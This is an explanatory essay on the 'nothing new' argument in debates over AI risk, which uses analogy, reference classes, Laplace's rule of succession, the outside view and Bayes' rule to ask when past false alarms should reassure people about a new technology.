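# The "nothing new" argument: how comparisons with past technologies can mislead about new risks

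## What is the "nothing new" argument?

The "nothing new" argument is the claim that a new danger needs no special concern because something like it has occurred before. People often make this argument in reply to warnings. They have made it about weapons, pollution and factory machinery, and in recent years about artificial intelligence (AI). It is a kind of reasoning by analogy, which means drawing a conclusion about an unfamiliar case from a familiar one.

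Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave typical examples of the "nothing new" argument on 22 June 2023 in a public debate, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). He opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. He recalled that Socrates opposed writing because people would lose their memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, that the Ottoman Empire banned it, and that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, argued that AI is unprecedented because it could design and produce improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had made the same argument about computers fifty years earlier. "This is not a new issue," he said. The audience moved three points towards his side.

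Earlier that month, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), whose firm invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He traced the fear of AI to the Greek myth of Prometheus, who brought fire to humanity and suffered for it. He granted that fire can burn down cities, but argued that the myth leaves out the larger benefit, since fire also kept people warm and safe and became a foundation of civilisation. He wrote that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a "moral panic", and that AI has now set off another.

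The argument was still common in the autumn of 2026. In September the political scientist John Mueller called fears of extinction by AI "hardly new" in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026). He compared them to predictions, made after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In November LeCun returned to the Ottoman ban in a post quoted in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). He had used the ban in 2023 as an example of a mistaken fear, but now used it as an example of rulers restricting a technology to stay in control, which he accused the head of the AI company Anthropic of wanting to do.

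### The parts of a comparison

When LeCun compares AI with the printing press, the press is the source case, the familiar case he reasons from. AI is the target case, the new one he reasons about. Most differences between the two, such as the press's need for ink, have no bearing on whether to worry about AI. A disanalogy is a difference that does affect whether the conclusion carries over from the source to the target. Bengio was offering a disanalogy, since printing presses have never designed better printing presses.

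LeCun answered Bengio's claim of novelty by pointing out that people had claimed novelty before. Andreessen argues the same way about jobs, noting that each wave of fear about automation has come with the assurance that "this time is different". Both draw their comparison from earlier claims that a technology was unprecedented, so even someone who points out a difference from past technologies can be told that such claims are nothing new.

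The technologies in Andreessen's list of panics, which are lighting, cars, radio and the internet, form a reference class, a group of past cases to which someone assigns a new case in order to estimate its outcome. The base rate is how often that outcome occurred within the group. If 100 inventions prompted warnings of disaster and disaster followed in four cases, the base rate is 4 per cent, which is a sensible starting estimate for someone who knows nothing else about the next such invention. AI belongs to many groups, including computer programs, labour-saving machines and technologies with military uses, and different groups will usually have different base rates. LeCun and Andreessen give examples rather than counting cases, and critics object that the examples include only technologies that turned out to be safe.

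A hidden premise is an unstated assumption that an argument needs for its conclusion to follow. For example, "It has rained all week, so the match is off" assumes that the pitch drains badly. Nearly all everyday arguments have hidden premises, and this is not a fault. Writing out the premise shows what someone would have to check.

### Four forms of the argument

People who call a danger nothing new may mean at least four different things.

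The argument from past harms is that the harm itself has always existed.

1. The new thing could cause a certain harm.
2. People suffered that harm before the new thing existed.
3. Hidden premise: the new thing will not make the harm much more common, more severe or harder to stop.

Conclusion: the new thing needs no special concern.

The "nothing new" argument dismisses a worry about a new technology on the grounds that the harm existed before it. For example, a father worries about bullying in his daughter's class group chat, and her grandmother answers that children were cruel to each other long before they had phones. She is right about the history, but her conclusion also assumes that the chat hasn't made bullying much worse. It may have, if a child who used to be safe at home in the evening can now be bullied there. Andreessen argues in the same way about fake pictures and videos, saying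 that people were already making and altering digital content before AI and that nobody should ban Photoshop. "The climate has always changed" has the same structure. The argument's unstated premise is that the marginal risk, which is the risk a new technology adds to what existing means already allow, is small.

The argument from false alarms concerns the warnings, and leaves the harm itself aside.

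1. People warned that various earlier technologies would bring disaster.
2. Those warnings were wrong.
3. Hidden premise: the new warning belongs in the same reference class as the old ones, and the remembered cases represent that class fairly.

Conclusion: the new warning is probably wrong too.

The "nothing new" argument resembles the way neighbours reason about an oversensitive car alarm. It has gone off on every windy night for months, so when it goes off again, they assume the cause is like the earlier ones and don't look out of the window. The earlier alarms cited in this argument include LeCun's example of trains and "bicycle face", an affliction that Victorians expected women to develop from cycling, which the columnist Marie Boran recalls in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026).

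In the argument from past coping, the earlier dangers were real and people dealt with them.

1. Earlier technologies brought real dangers.
2. People adapted to those dangers at a bearable cost.
3. Hidden premise: whatever made adaptation possible then, such as time, warning signs and the chance to learn from small failures, will be present again.

Conclusion: people will adapt to the new danger.

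A student who has passed every exam by revising the night before expects to pass the next one. That record is good evidence as long as one night is still enough to learn the material. *We've Been Here Before* (Komninou, 2026) makes a mild version of the "nothing new" argument, with examples from Socrates to the word processor. Komninou writes that earlier worries did not stop the technologies but shaped how people adopted them, slowly and with enough pushback to make developers and institutions take the harm to people seriously. If she is right that worrying helped people cope, there is reason for optimism but little reason to discourage people from voicing their worries.

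Finally, the argument from degree is that the new thing differs from the old only in amount.

1. The new thing does what an older thing did, only more of it, or faster, or more cheaply.
2. People could manage the older thing.
3. Hidden premise: nothing important changes between the old amount and the new one, so that what worked before will still work.

Conclusion: people can manage the new thing.

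The "nothing new" argument puts a new technology in a familiar category, which leaves only differences of amount to discuss. Someone who cooks well for four people reasons similarly when they agree to cook for forty because the recipe is the same. They assume that the oven and pans are big enough and the afternoon is long enough. Describing the atomic bomb as "just another bomb" is an example of the argument, as is Andreessen's description of AI as "a computer program like any other". French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun, speaking at the VivaTech technology fair, put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the same category as the printing press.

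### How the forms come apart

The four forms make different claims about the past, so one can hold where another fails. Swindlers existed long before email, so the grandmother's kind of reply is historically correct about email fraud. But anyone who warned that email would bring a great deal of fraud was also correct, so that warning cannot be listed as a false alarm. The fear that train passengers would suffocate was a false alarm, but no traveller had ever suffered that harm, so the argument from past harms does not apply to it.

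Household electricity brought a new kind of danger, electrocution, which candles and gas lamps had not posed, but people managed it with insulation, fuses and building codes. A familiar danger, meanwhile, can exceed existing protections just by growing larger. A river flood that rises a metre above the record differs from earlier floods only in amount, yet it may go over a wall that held back all of them.

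The same event can even be counted as either a false alarm or an example of past coping. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) lists the Millennium Bug among past apocalyptic warnings about technology. Many computers stored the year as two digits, and people feared that at midnight on 31 December 1999 aircraft would crash and nuclear attacks would begin. George Pitcher, who worked on the problem in Britain's Cabinet Office, says that none of this happened "because we were on top of it". If he is right, the warning was sound and people coped by fixing the problem, but if the computers would have kept working anyway, it was a false alarm. On the first reading, people should do the repair work again when the next warning comes, while on the second they could save the money.

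### Three conclusions that speakers run together

People who say "nothing new" may also mean that the danger isn't real, that it is real but familiar, or that existing institutions can handle it. Past false alarms tend to support the first conclusion, past harms and the argument that the new technology differs only in degree tend to support the second, and past success in coping tends to support the third. But speakers move quickly between these conclusions, often within a paragraph.

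Yann LeCun's statements in October 2026 are an example. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he flatly denied the danger. Less than two weeks later in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, according to Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, a report in Korean. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. This comparison implies that AI could be dangerous without such standards, as jets would be, but that engineers know how to handle the risk. The two views are compatible, since they may concern different dangers, but they need separate evidence, because the safety record of jets has no bearing on whether a takeover is possible.

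All three conclusions appear in Andreessen's essay. He considers five risks and calls four of them unreal: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, cause mass unemployment or produce crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, and describes it as a feature of every tool since "fire and rocks". He notes that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, so the authorities can enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. It is coherent to reach different verdicts on different risks, but Andreessen uses fire to support both verdicts. In the Prometheus passage he uses it to help explain why people exaggerate the danger of extinction, and in the passage on misuse he uses it as the model of a real danger that people live with. Fire did burn down cities, so it is a better example of a danger that was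 worth accepting than of one that never existed.

The claim that existing institutions are adequate for AI is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that existing laws apply to it. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws and regulations, with modifications, are adequate for any threat from AI, and cites two unlikely allies. President Trump had written that the existing criminal and civil justice system could find the "BAD" in AI very easily. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had written that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". But Khan also wrote that new efforts can and must go ahead alongside enforcement. Her claim that existing laws apply to AI leaves open whether they are enough, and on that question she and Trump seem further apart than Lind suggests.

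### Why the argument appeals

The "nothing new" argument is appealing partly because there is little other evidence about the future. A listener who cannot judge a technical dispute about AI can still ask how similar disputes ended. Much competent judgement relies on precedent in this way. A doctor who sees a patient with a headache thinks first of the common causes, and an insurer sets a new driver's premium using the records of other new drivers. Refusing to use precedent would mean treating each warning as if it were the first.

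Many past warnings also went further than their evidence. Boran describes "grey goo", the idea that self-replicating nanomachines might consume the living world. It began as two paragraphs in a 1986 book by Eric Drexler, who by 2004 wished he had never coined the term. Britain's Royal Society examined the scenario and judged it too remote to concern regulators. Boran also cites a 1999 paper by George Gaskell, of the London School of Economics, which found that the volume of media coverage, rather than the actual risk, predicted public fear. If that holds generally, widespread alarm is poor evidence of danger, and people have a good reason to discount it.

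Caution also has drawbacks. Komninou observes that organisations that hold back a new tool may leave their staff disengaged and behind, and that these problems build up slowly and quietly. The argument can also comfort people who are frightened. In the headline of *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, Schlott (2026) acknowledges the fear, then appeals to history to reassure readers that technology makes lives better.

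Some people who use the argument also acknowledge its limits. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a moral panic may contain a legitimate concern. Boran acknowledges that the loudest alarms about AI now come from the people who build it, while earlier alarms came from outside moralists, and she calls this "a genuinely new development". But there is a partial precedent for this too. Komninou describes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose work on self-regulating systems in the 1940s and 1950s underlies much of today's AI. In 1949 he was already warning that machines would do what people ask of them, which may differ from what people ought to ask.

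## When does the past tell us about a new risk?

Past cases are good evidence about a new one when the causes of the earlier outcomes are also present in the new case. This condition is often hard to check. Philosophers working on analogy have tried to make it precise, while psychologists and forecasters have argued over how far to trust the statistics of earlier cases.

### Similarities and causes

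A forager finds a mushroom that looks like the ones they have eaten safely for years. The colour, size and season all match. It may still be a death cap, which people sometimes mistake for an edible species. The earlier mushrooms were safe because they lacked a toxin, and the forager can't tell from colour or size whether this one lacks it too.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse offered a way to describe this mistake, explained in Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). Hesse wrote an analogy as a table with one column for the source case and one for the target case. She called similarities between the cases horizontal relations, because they run across the table, and causal links within each case vertical relations, because they run down the columns. The forager's table has many horizontal matches but no causal link from a mushroom's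 colour to its safety. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, and she ruled out an analogy if the target was known to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source.

Bartha thinks these requirements are broadly right but exclude some good analogies, so he proposes two conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the source case. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference between the two cases. A difference is critical if it removes something the connection depends on. Anyone using this test therefore has to explain first why the source case turned out as it did.

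Yann LeCun gives the example of people who feared that train passengers would be unable to breathe. They were wrong because speed by itself does not stop lungs from working. That explanation also applies to faster trains, but not to AI. Someone who cites trains in a debate about AI needs a different connection, most likely that people may tend to overrate the dangers of unfamiliar machines. That tendency could also affect warnings about AI, since people are still the ones giving them.

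An extra similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. Bartha describes an argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder to sustain, so this extra similarity is a reason to expect less life on Mars today. Two cases also don't need to look alike for a comparison to work. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things are similar. A bank run and a crush at a theatre exit share few visible features, but in both, each person's hurry gives everyone else a reason to hurry.

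A long list of similarities still has some value. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour and its crooked path. He predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted laboratory electricity, although nobody knew of a causal link between that property and the other twelve. He was right, and Bartha uses the case to show that Hesse's demand for known causes is too strict. But Franklin's own conclusion was "Let the experiment be made." An analogy as loose as his is good enough when it can be easily tested, but much less useful when the only test is to go ahead and see whether disaster follows.

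### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

Even when we understand what caused an outcome, we can ask why causes should keep working as they have so far. David Hume raised this question, now called the problem of induction, in 1739. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument as a dilemma. We cannot prove by logic alone that the future will resemble the past, because we can suppose that the course of nature changes without contradicting ourselves. We cannot prove it from experience either, because every argument from experience already relies on it.

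Bertrand Russell illustrated Hume's problem of induction in 1912, in *On Induction*, with a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and then wrings its neck. He concluded that repetition can make an outcome more probable but never certain. This problem applies equally to reassuring and alarming predictions, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. In practice, the example shows why it helps to know what causes a pattern. The man fed the chicken because he meant to eat it, so the chicken would not have found its meals reassuring if it had known the reason for them.

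Russell thought that people could do better than the chicken by looking for laws that hold more widely. The rule that unsupported bodies fall through the air has exceptions, such as balloons and aeroplanes. The laws of motion and gravitation explain both why most things fall and why balloons rise. Someone who knows those laws can predict how a new kind of flying machine will behave, which they could not do just from watching things fall.

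### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much a run of good outcomes should reassure someone who has no other evidence. By his rule of succession, after n trials without disaster, the chance of disaster on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

Laplace assumed that, before the first trial, every rate of disaster from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. One way to derive the formula is to picture a line with a mark placed on it at random. Each trial is a dart that also lands at random, and a dart to the left of the mark is a disaster, so the position of the mark sets the disaster rate. If n darts have all landed to the right, the mark and the darts make n + 1 points, which divide the line into n + 2 gaps. For someone who can't see the line, the next dart is equally likely to land in any gap, and only one gap is to the left of the mark, so the probability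 of disaster is 1/(n + 2).

After 100 harmless technologies, the chance that the next one brings disaster is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. Most people would accept that chance of a minor loss, but not of a ruined city. The risk also adds up, and by the same reasoning the chance that the next 100 technologies are all harmless is 101/201, or about one half.

The calculation assumes that the next case comes from the same pool as the earlier ones. Drawing 100 white marbles from a jar is good evidence about the next marble from that jar, but not about a marble from a different jar. When this assumption is false, the rule can fail badly, as it does for the chicken. After 100 days of meals, the rule gives the chicken a 1 in 102 chance of disaster the next day. The estimate shrinks with every meal, so it is lowest on the morning the chicken dies. People who apply the rule to the years without nuclear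 war make the same assumption.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace warned that counting cases works only if they are equally possible, and that judging how possible each one is can be delicate. In his best-known use of the rule, he took recorded history as 5,000 years and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. Critics have mocked this figure, but *The sun always rises?* (2009) quotes his next sentence, where he wrote that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what causes days and seasons. Knowledge of causes can also raise the estimated danger, as it would for a chicken that understood why the farmer feeds it.

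### Which past cases count?

Before anyone can apply the rule, they have to decide which cases to count. Suppose that a company develops a new gas for household refrigerators, and a regulator wants to know how likely it is to cause serious harm. The regulator could compare it with at least three groups, for which these figures are invented:

| Reference class | Past cases | Cases of serious harm | Base rate |
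|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Household appliances | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| New industrial chemicals | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Refrigerant gases | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The new product belongs to all three groups, so the regulator could defend an estimate of 1, 10 or 40 per cent. This is called the reference class problem. Considering what could cause harm helps to narrow the choice. Any harm to the air would come from the gas rather than the door or the shelves, which favours using the refrigerant gases as the comparison. But there are only ten of them, so one more harmful case would change the base rate considerably.

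In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky illustrated this trade-off with book sales. A forecaster could compare a new book with others by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. The broadest group provides the most data but may be too mixed for a useful comparison. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new book may sell far more or far fewer copies than any of them.

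With AI, the disagreement can be much wider. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, listed three ways people had classified an AI able to improve itself. One commenter grouped the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by that commenter's count had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to choose, he would group it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. After either event, anyone who had expected things to go on as before would have looked far too cautious. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

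### The case for the outside view

Reference classes are hard to choose, but there is strong evidence that people use them too little. Kahneman and Tversky observed that a planner can predict how long a project will take either by thinking through its steps and difficulties or by looking at how long similar projects usually took. Kahneman later called these the inside view and the outside view.

The inside view tends to make planners too optimistic, even when they know the project well. A building may be late because of a strike, bad weather or a missing delivery, each of which is unlikely. But if 20 independent problems each have a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people don't sense how quickly such small chances add up. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays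 ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. The experimenters also asked about similar work in the past, and the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline, so they had the information they needed but had not used it.

The outside view also accounts for problems that nobody has thought of, as Bent Flyvbjerg points out in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022). Whatever went wrong in past projects has already affected their final costs and dates, so a forecaster who uses those results doesn't need to list the causes. This is an advantage in judging new technologies, where the list of possible problems is sure to be incomplete.

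People often reject such comparisons because they believe their own case is unique. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 information technology projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with cost overruns that were five percentage points higher on average. The researchers then searched 6,219 other projects for precedents for the 59 rated seven or more, and found a similar earlier project for every one, in the same organisation or industry. One manager had given the top rating to a project to install a standard software package, explaining that it was the package's first use in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other places.

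A manager might call a project unique because it is difficult, so the link between ratings and overruns does not prove that believing a project unique makes it go over budget. The researchers did check complexity and several other features, and found that none had a significant effect on its own. Their search for precedents is more striking because it shows how readily experienced people see novelty where there is little. This gives Marc Andreessen some reason to distrust the phrase "this time is different".

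However, the managers in this research expected too little trouble, and the record of similar projects would have made them more cautious. People who make the "nothing new" argument use the record to argue that others expect too much trouble. The outside view may also correct excessive worry, but studies of late essays and costly software are not evidence that it does.

Defenders of the outside view also recognise its limits. Kahneman and Tversky called many prediction problems "essentially unique", because forecasters have little or no relevant data on similar cases. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Flyvbjerg acknowledges in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes without precedent. He still expects it to help most with unfamiliar technologies,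 even though suitable comparisons for them are harder to find.

### When the causes differ

In *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for essays and shopping but objects when people extend it to cases with different causes. He discusses Plato's argument that life must follow death just as waking follows sleep. A character replies that a candle which burns out does not light itself again the next day. Both comparisons fit on the surface, but neither helps explain what happens when a person dies. Yudkowsky argues that people who each find a different comparison obvious have no way to settle the matter, whereas people who disagree about causes can look for evidence about how the process works.

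He explains the difference by imagining balls drawn from a barrel. A student's next essay is like one more ball from the same barrel, because it resembles the earlier essays about as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same things delay all of them. Farming, industry and self-improving AI differ far more from one another, so calling them all "growth modes" isn't enough to treat them as draws from the same barrel.

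A long trend can be misleading for the same reason. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power over several decades. He was willing to extend the trend from 2008 to 2015, but not past the arrival of machines that think a million times faster than the engineers who had produced the trend. A commenter made a good objection, also based on causes, that engineers already used computers to design chips and that progress had not sped up because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last.

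Hanson replied that an imperfect comparison is usually better than none. In an earlier exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky had said that the outside view needs nearly identical past cases, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what they want to conclude. Hanson answered that a forecaster could still collect past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and see how many came true. He argued that people predict so poorly from the inside view that even a rough comparison with past cases usually does much better. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should compare a new forecast with those predictions, rather than with predictions by people whose names end in N. In 2010 Hanson added that the two views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are.

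Hanson is right that causal stories can be wrong too, and inventing a detailed one may only make a person more confident in a mistake. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a much later review of the debate, concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better on the side predictions that could already be checked. But Yudkowsky's objection still applies to anyone who names a reference class and assumes that settles the question. If a regulator is assessing a gas, having 200 household appliances to count does not make their base rate relevant.

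Forecasters can often use precedent for one part of a problem but not another. In 2004 a Swedish official asked Flyvbjerg to help estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants and storing their waste. No country had carried out such a programme, and Flyvbjerg thought he had nothing to offer. The official suggested using Flyvbjerg's figures on cost overruns for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, and raising the estimate as more became known. This was reasonable, because planners can be too optimistic about a power plant for much the same reasons as about a tunnel. But the official could not have used those figures to estimate whether the waste would stay sealed for centuries, since road and tunnel budgets do not depend on how radioactive waste behaves.

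## Do past false alarms make a new warning less credible?

People have raised false alarms about coffee, novels, railways and the radio. That record gives some reason to doubt the next warning, because a warning is weak evidence of danger if people warn about nearly everything. But a listener who learns little from a warning should keep their earlier estimate of the risk, which may already be worrying.

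### The coffee argument

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay about an online thread on past fears of coffee. He took its argument to be that people had worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI would be safe too. He called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and compared it to reasoning that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. But intelligent people kept making the argument, so he looked for a better one that they might have in mind.

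People who cite past false alarms may mean that most technologies turn out well. Alexander objects that people argue the same way about overpopulation and "global cooling", which are not technologies. His objection seems hasty, because a base rate for technologies would be relevant to AI even if the people who cite it also misuse it elsewhere. They could also mean that predictions of the end of the world have a terrible record, since the world has never ended. This reading doesn't explain why anyone would mention coffee, which was not feared as a threat to the world. Alexander also replies that warnings about overpopulation predicted many deaths rather than the end of the world, and that mass death has often happened, as in the Black Death and the Second World War.

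A more modest reading is that one false alarm proves alarms can be wrong. This refutes only someone who is completely certain that AI is dangerous, and few people are. Alexander compares it to pointing to a lottery winner, which gives nobody else a reason to expect to win.

The coffee story might also be a reminder of many similar panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander responds that people have worried too little about other dangers, including tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin. To turn the reminder into a rule of thumb, someone would have to show that needless panic is more common than neglect, and he doubts that anyone has. He has the same objection to the claim that people are biased towards worry, because it is just as easy to claim that they are biased towards ignoring frightening problems.

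Finally, the coffee story might be one small piece of evidence among many. Alexander imagines someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If the speaker came across this fact by chance, it should make a listener slightly more confident that Russia will win. If the speaker went looking for facts that favour Russia, it should make hardly any difference, because almost any army is good at something. The coffee story is similarly weak evidence unless the speaker picked it fairly from all past worries.

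Alexander ended the essay still unsure what people who use the argument are thinking. In a footnote he added that coffee is a poor example. Kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and he says that people who organised in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. Other warnings that people now laugh at were also partly right. Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and few people today can recite an epic poem. Machines did put textile workers out of work. People who call these alarms false often mean that the losses were worth it, but those who lost their thrones or jobs might have disagreed.

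### Lists that leave out the true alarms

In a 2023 debate, Yann LeCun recommended a website that collects old newspaper clippings with mistaken predictions about new technologies. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* is a similar collection of scares about chemicals and consumer products. These collections can't show how often warnings are wrong, because they leave out the warnings that were right.

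This is survivorship bias, the error of looking only at cases that passed some filter. Lists of foolish alarms include only warnings that turned out to be wrong. People who warned that hydrogen airships were too dangerous for passengers were right, so their warning doesn't appear. Someone could compile a hundred false alarms whether they made up a tenth of all alarms or nine tenths, so such a list doesn't show how often alarms are false.

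Critics of LeCun and Marc Andreessen conclude that their argument begs the question, because it groups AI with technologies that all proved safe when AI's safety is the point in dispute. This is a fair objection to anyone who offers only a list of such technologies, but it does not show that many technologies are dangerous. LeCun could answer it by counting both true and false alarms.

### How much a warning should count

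Even a complete count of past false alarms would not show how much a new warning should change someone's mind. That can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The formula requires three numbers: the probability, before the warning, that the technology is dangerous (called the prior), how often dangerous technologies are preceded by warnings, and how often safe ones are.

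Suppose that 5 per cent of new technologies are dangerous, meaning that they would do serious harm if nobody took precautions. People warn about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, but they also warn about 60 per cent of the safe ones. The builders of a technology warn about it less often, in 50 per cent of dangerous cases and 5 per cent of safe ones. For 2,000 technologies, these invented figures give the following result:

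| | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All technologies | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Somebody warned | 90 | 1,140 | about 7% |
| The builders warned | 50 | 95 | about 34% |
| Nobody warned | 10 | 760 | about 1% |

In this imaginary world, 1,140 of the 1,230 alarms are false, or about 93 per cent. A sceptic could compile a long and accurate list of them, yet a new warning still raises the probability that a technology is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 7. Frequent false alarms make a warning weak evidence of danger, but a warning would lower the probability only if people warned about a larger share of safe technologies than of dangerous ones.

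The calculation is shorter with odds, where a prior of 5 per cent is 1 to 19. An ordinary warning is 1.5 times as common before dangerous technologies as before safe ones, so it raises the odds to 1.5 to 19. A warning from the builders is ten times as common, so it raises them to 10 to 19, or about 34 per cent.

That larger jump depends on builders rarely warning about safe products. This assumption is plausible because they usually have money and reputation at stake, but there are exceptions. In the 1880s Thomas Edison campaigned against the dangers of alternating current while selling a rival direct-current system. Some critics suspect that AI companies talk of catastrophe to advertise how powerful their products are. If builders warned about 25 per cent of safe technologies instead of 5 per cent, their warning would raise the estimated risk only to about 10 per cent.

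### What the counts show

Some people who worry about AI have asked for real figures to replace invented ones. One proposal was to pay researchers up to $20,000 to compile past claims that a technology would bring catastrophe. They would record whether several of the technology's developers shared the fear, and whether the claim could have survived scrutiny at the time. No such general dataset seems to exist yet, but there are two useful counts of warnings about health and the environment.

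Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used decades of later research to judge the warnings in 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had published the list of cases in 1977, when many of the warnings would have been judged differently, so it is much less likely that anyone chose the cases because their warnings had proved true or false.

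Mazur also found that true and false warnings tended to differ from the start. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a citizens' group, and when they appeared on their own rather than amid other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. These are only tendencies, and Resources cites Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides, as an exception. Carson wrote as a journalist and citizen, for readers who remembered a recent false alarm about contaminated cranberries, but her warning about wildlife was sound.

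The other count appears in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The agency's first volume, published in 2001, had the opposite filter from a list of foolish alarms, because every case in it was a real danger that people had neglected. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases in which critics alleged that governments had regulated a minor or imaginary risk. They checked each against reviews by scientific bodies and reached these verdicts:

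| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---:|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no government regulated | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false positive | 4 |

One of the four genuine false positives was the American campaign against swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a flu virus similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Officials feared an epidemic because every previous new strain had caused a major one, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare neurological disease, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision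 was far from obviously wrong given the science of the time, which would mean that a false alarm can still be reasonable.

The other three concerned warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

The figure of 4 in 88 understates how many of the warnings were false, because Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted and scientists were now highly confident that the risk did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism counts instead as an unregulated alarm, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. So does the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. Some of the unsettled cases, such as the fear that mobile phones cause brain cancer, may also turn out to be false alarms. A 2024 review for the World Health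 Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the research for counting risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he wrote, the researchers had treated cautious regulatory assumptions as established facts. The list gives his complaint some support, because it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk even though America's food regulator regards it as generally safe.

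Still, the 88 cases came from people who thought they had found false alarms. If only half of the 28 verdicts of real risk are correct, the critics mistook 14 real dangers for imaginary ones. Many of the cases came from the American Council on Science and Health's list of unfounded scares. By the chapter's verdicts, six scares on that list, including asbestos in schools, were real risks, and only two were false positives.

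Communication technologies have a different record. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how similar fears have followed novels, radio, comic books, television, video games and social media. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones, but in 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking.

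Orben divides the cycle into four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians pass the question to scientists. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they lack a theory that would let them build on research into earlier technologies. Before they can give useful answers, the public starts worrying about a newer technology and the cycle begins again.

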